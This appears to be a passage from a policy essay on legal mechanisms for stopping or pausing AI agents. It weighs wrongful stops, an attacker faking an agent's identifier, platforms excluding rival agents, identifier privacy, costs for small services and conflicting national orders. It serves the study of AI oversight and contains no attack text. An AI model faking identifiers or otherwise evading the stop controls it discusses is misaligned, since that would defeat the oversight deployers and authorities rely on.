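Any new way to stop an agent could also be used to stop one wrongly. A rival could falsely report the recruitment agent as faulty. An attacker could copy its identifier and send spam, and several services might then block the real agent. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the expertise to defend themselves against such accusations. They recommend digital signatures to make identifiers harder to fake, and say that an identifier should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

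Signatures cannot prevent an honest mistake. To limit the damage, a pause on the email queue could end after an hour unless the firm or an authority extended it.

Too much caution about stopping can also do harm, since people often fail to use the stops they already have. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, where his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Heavy penalties for mistaken stops would make such hesitation more likely.

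A stop duty could also help platforms exclude competitors. A job board that sold its own recruitment agent might call a rival's agent dangerous, and the courts could take years to resolve the dispute. LinkedIn's litigation with hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's site, lasted more than five years and ended with an order against hiQ.

Separate channels for agents could make exclusion harder to detect. A job board, for example, could open an agent channel but make it slow or expensive. Similarly, after a US court ordered Apple to allow links to purchases outside its apps, Apple charged a commission on those purchases and restricted where the links could appear. The court held Apple in contempt and an appeals court upheld that finding, but the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the case.

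These risks are much smaller when the deployer requests the stop, because the platform does not have to judge whether the agent is dangerous. A law could require platforms to obey those requests promptly. It could also require written reasons and a quick review when a platform blocks a competitor's agent on its own initiative.

Identifiers raise a privacy problem because they can work like the cookies that track people across websites. If the job board, email service and calendar service compared their records, they could tell whom the recruitment firm was interviewing. Chan and colleagues also warn that governments could force companies to reveal who used a particular system. In later work on agent infrastructure, they suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and release it only when necessary, such as for legal action.

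Giving an agent a new identifier for each task would limit tracking but make the agent harder to recognise after a restart. As a compromise, the vendor could keep a private record linking the identifiers. Services could then report a problem without being able to follow the firm's agent from one task to the next.

For a small job board, even a staffed emergency contact could be expensive. Identifier requirements could also exclude people who run open-source agents themselves and have no vendor to issue an identifier. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automated issuing the certificates websites use for secure connections, as a possible model. The law could set duties by the size of the service. A small service might only have to honour revoked credentials and publish a working contact address, while a large platform would have to let customers pause and cancel pending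 actions.

Conflicting orders from different countries are harder to resolve. The recruitment firm might be in Spain, its vendor in California and its email service in Ireland. Courts already disagree about how far an order to an internet company can reach. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. Perez's proposal does not cover this issue.

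An order limited to one country can still have effects elsewhere, as Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed. ControlAI raises the possibility of an international kill switch, which could reduce conflicts if governments agreed on who controlled it. However, a mistaken order would then affect every country at once.

Pausing pending actions is usually the safest response to conflicting orders. The email service could hold the 340 letters while the authorities decided which order applied. It could not hold a hospital's urgent requests for drugs, so the law would have to set in advance which authority's order takes priority.
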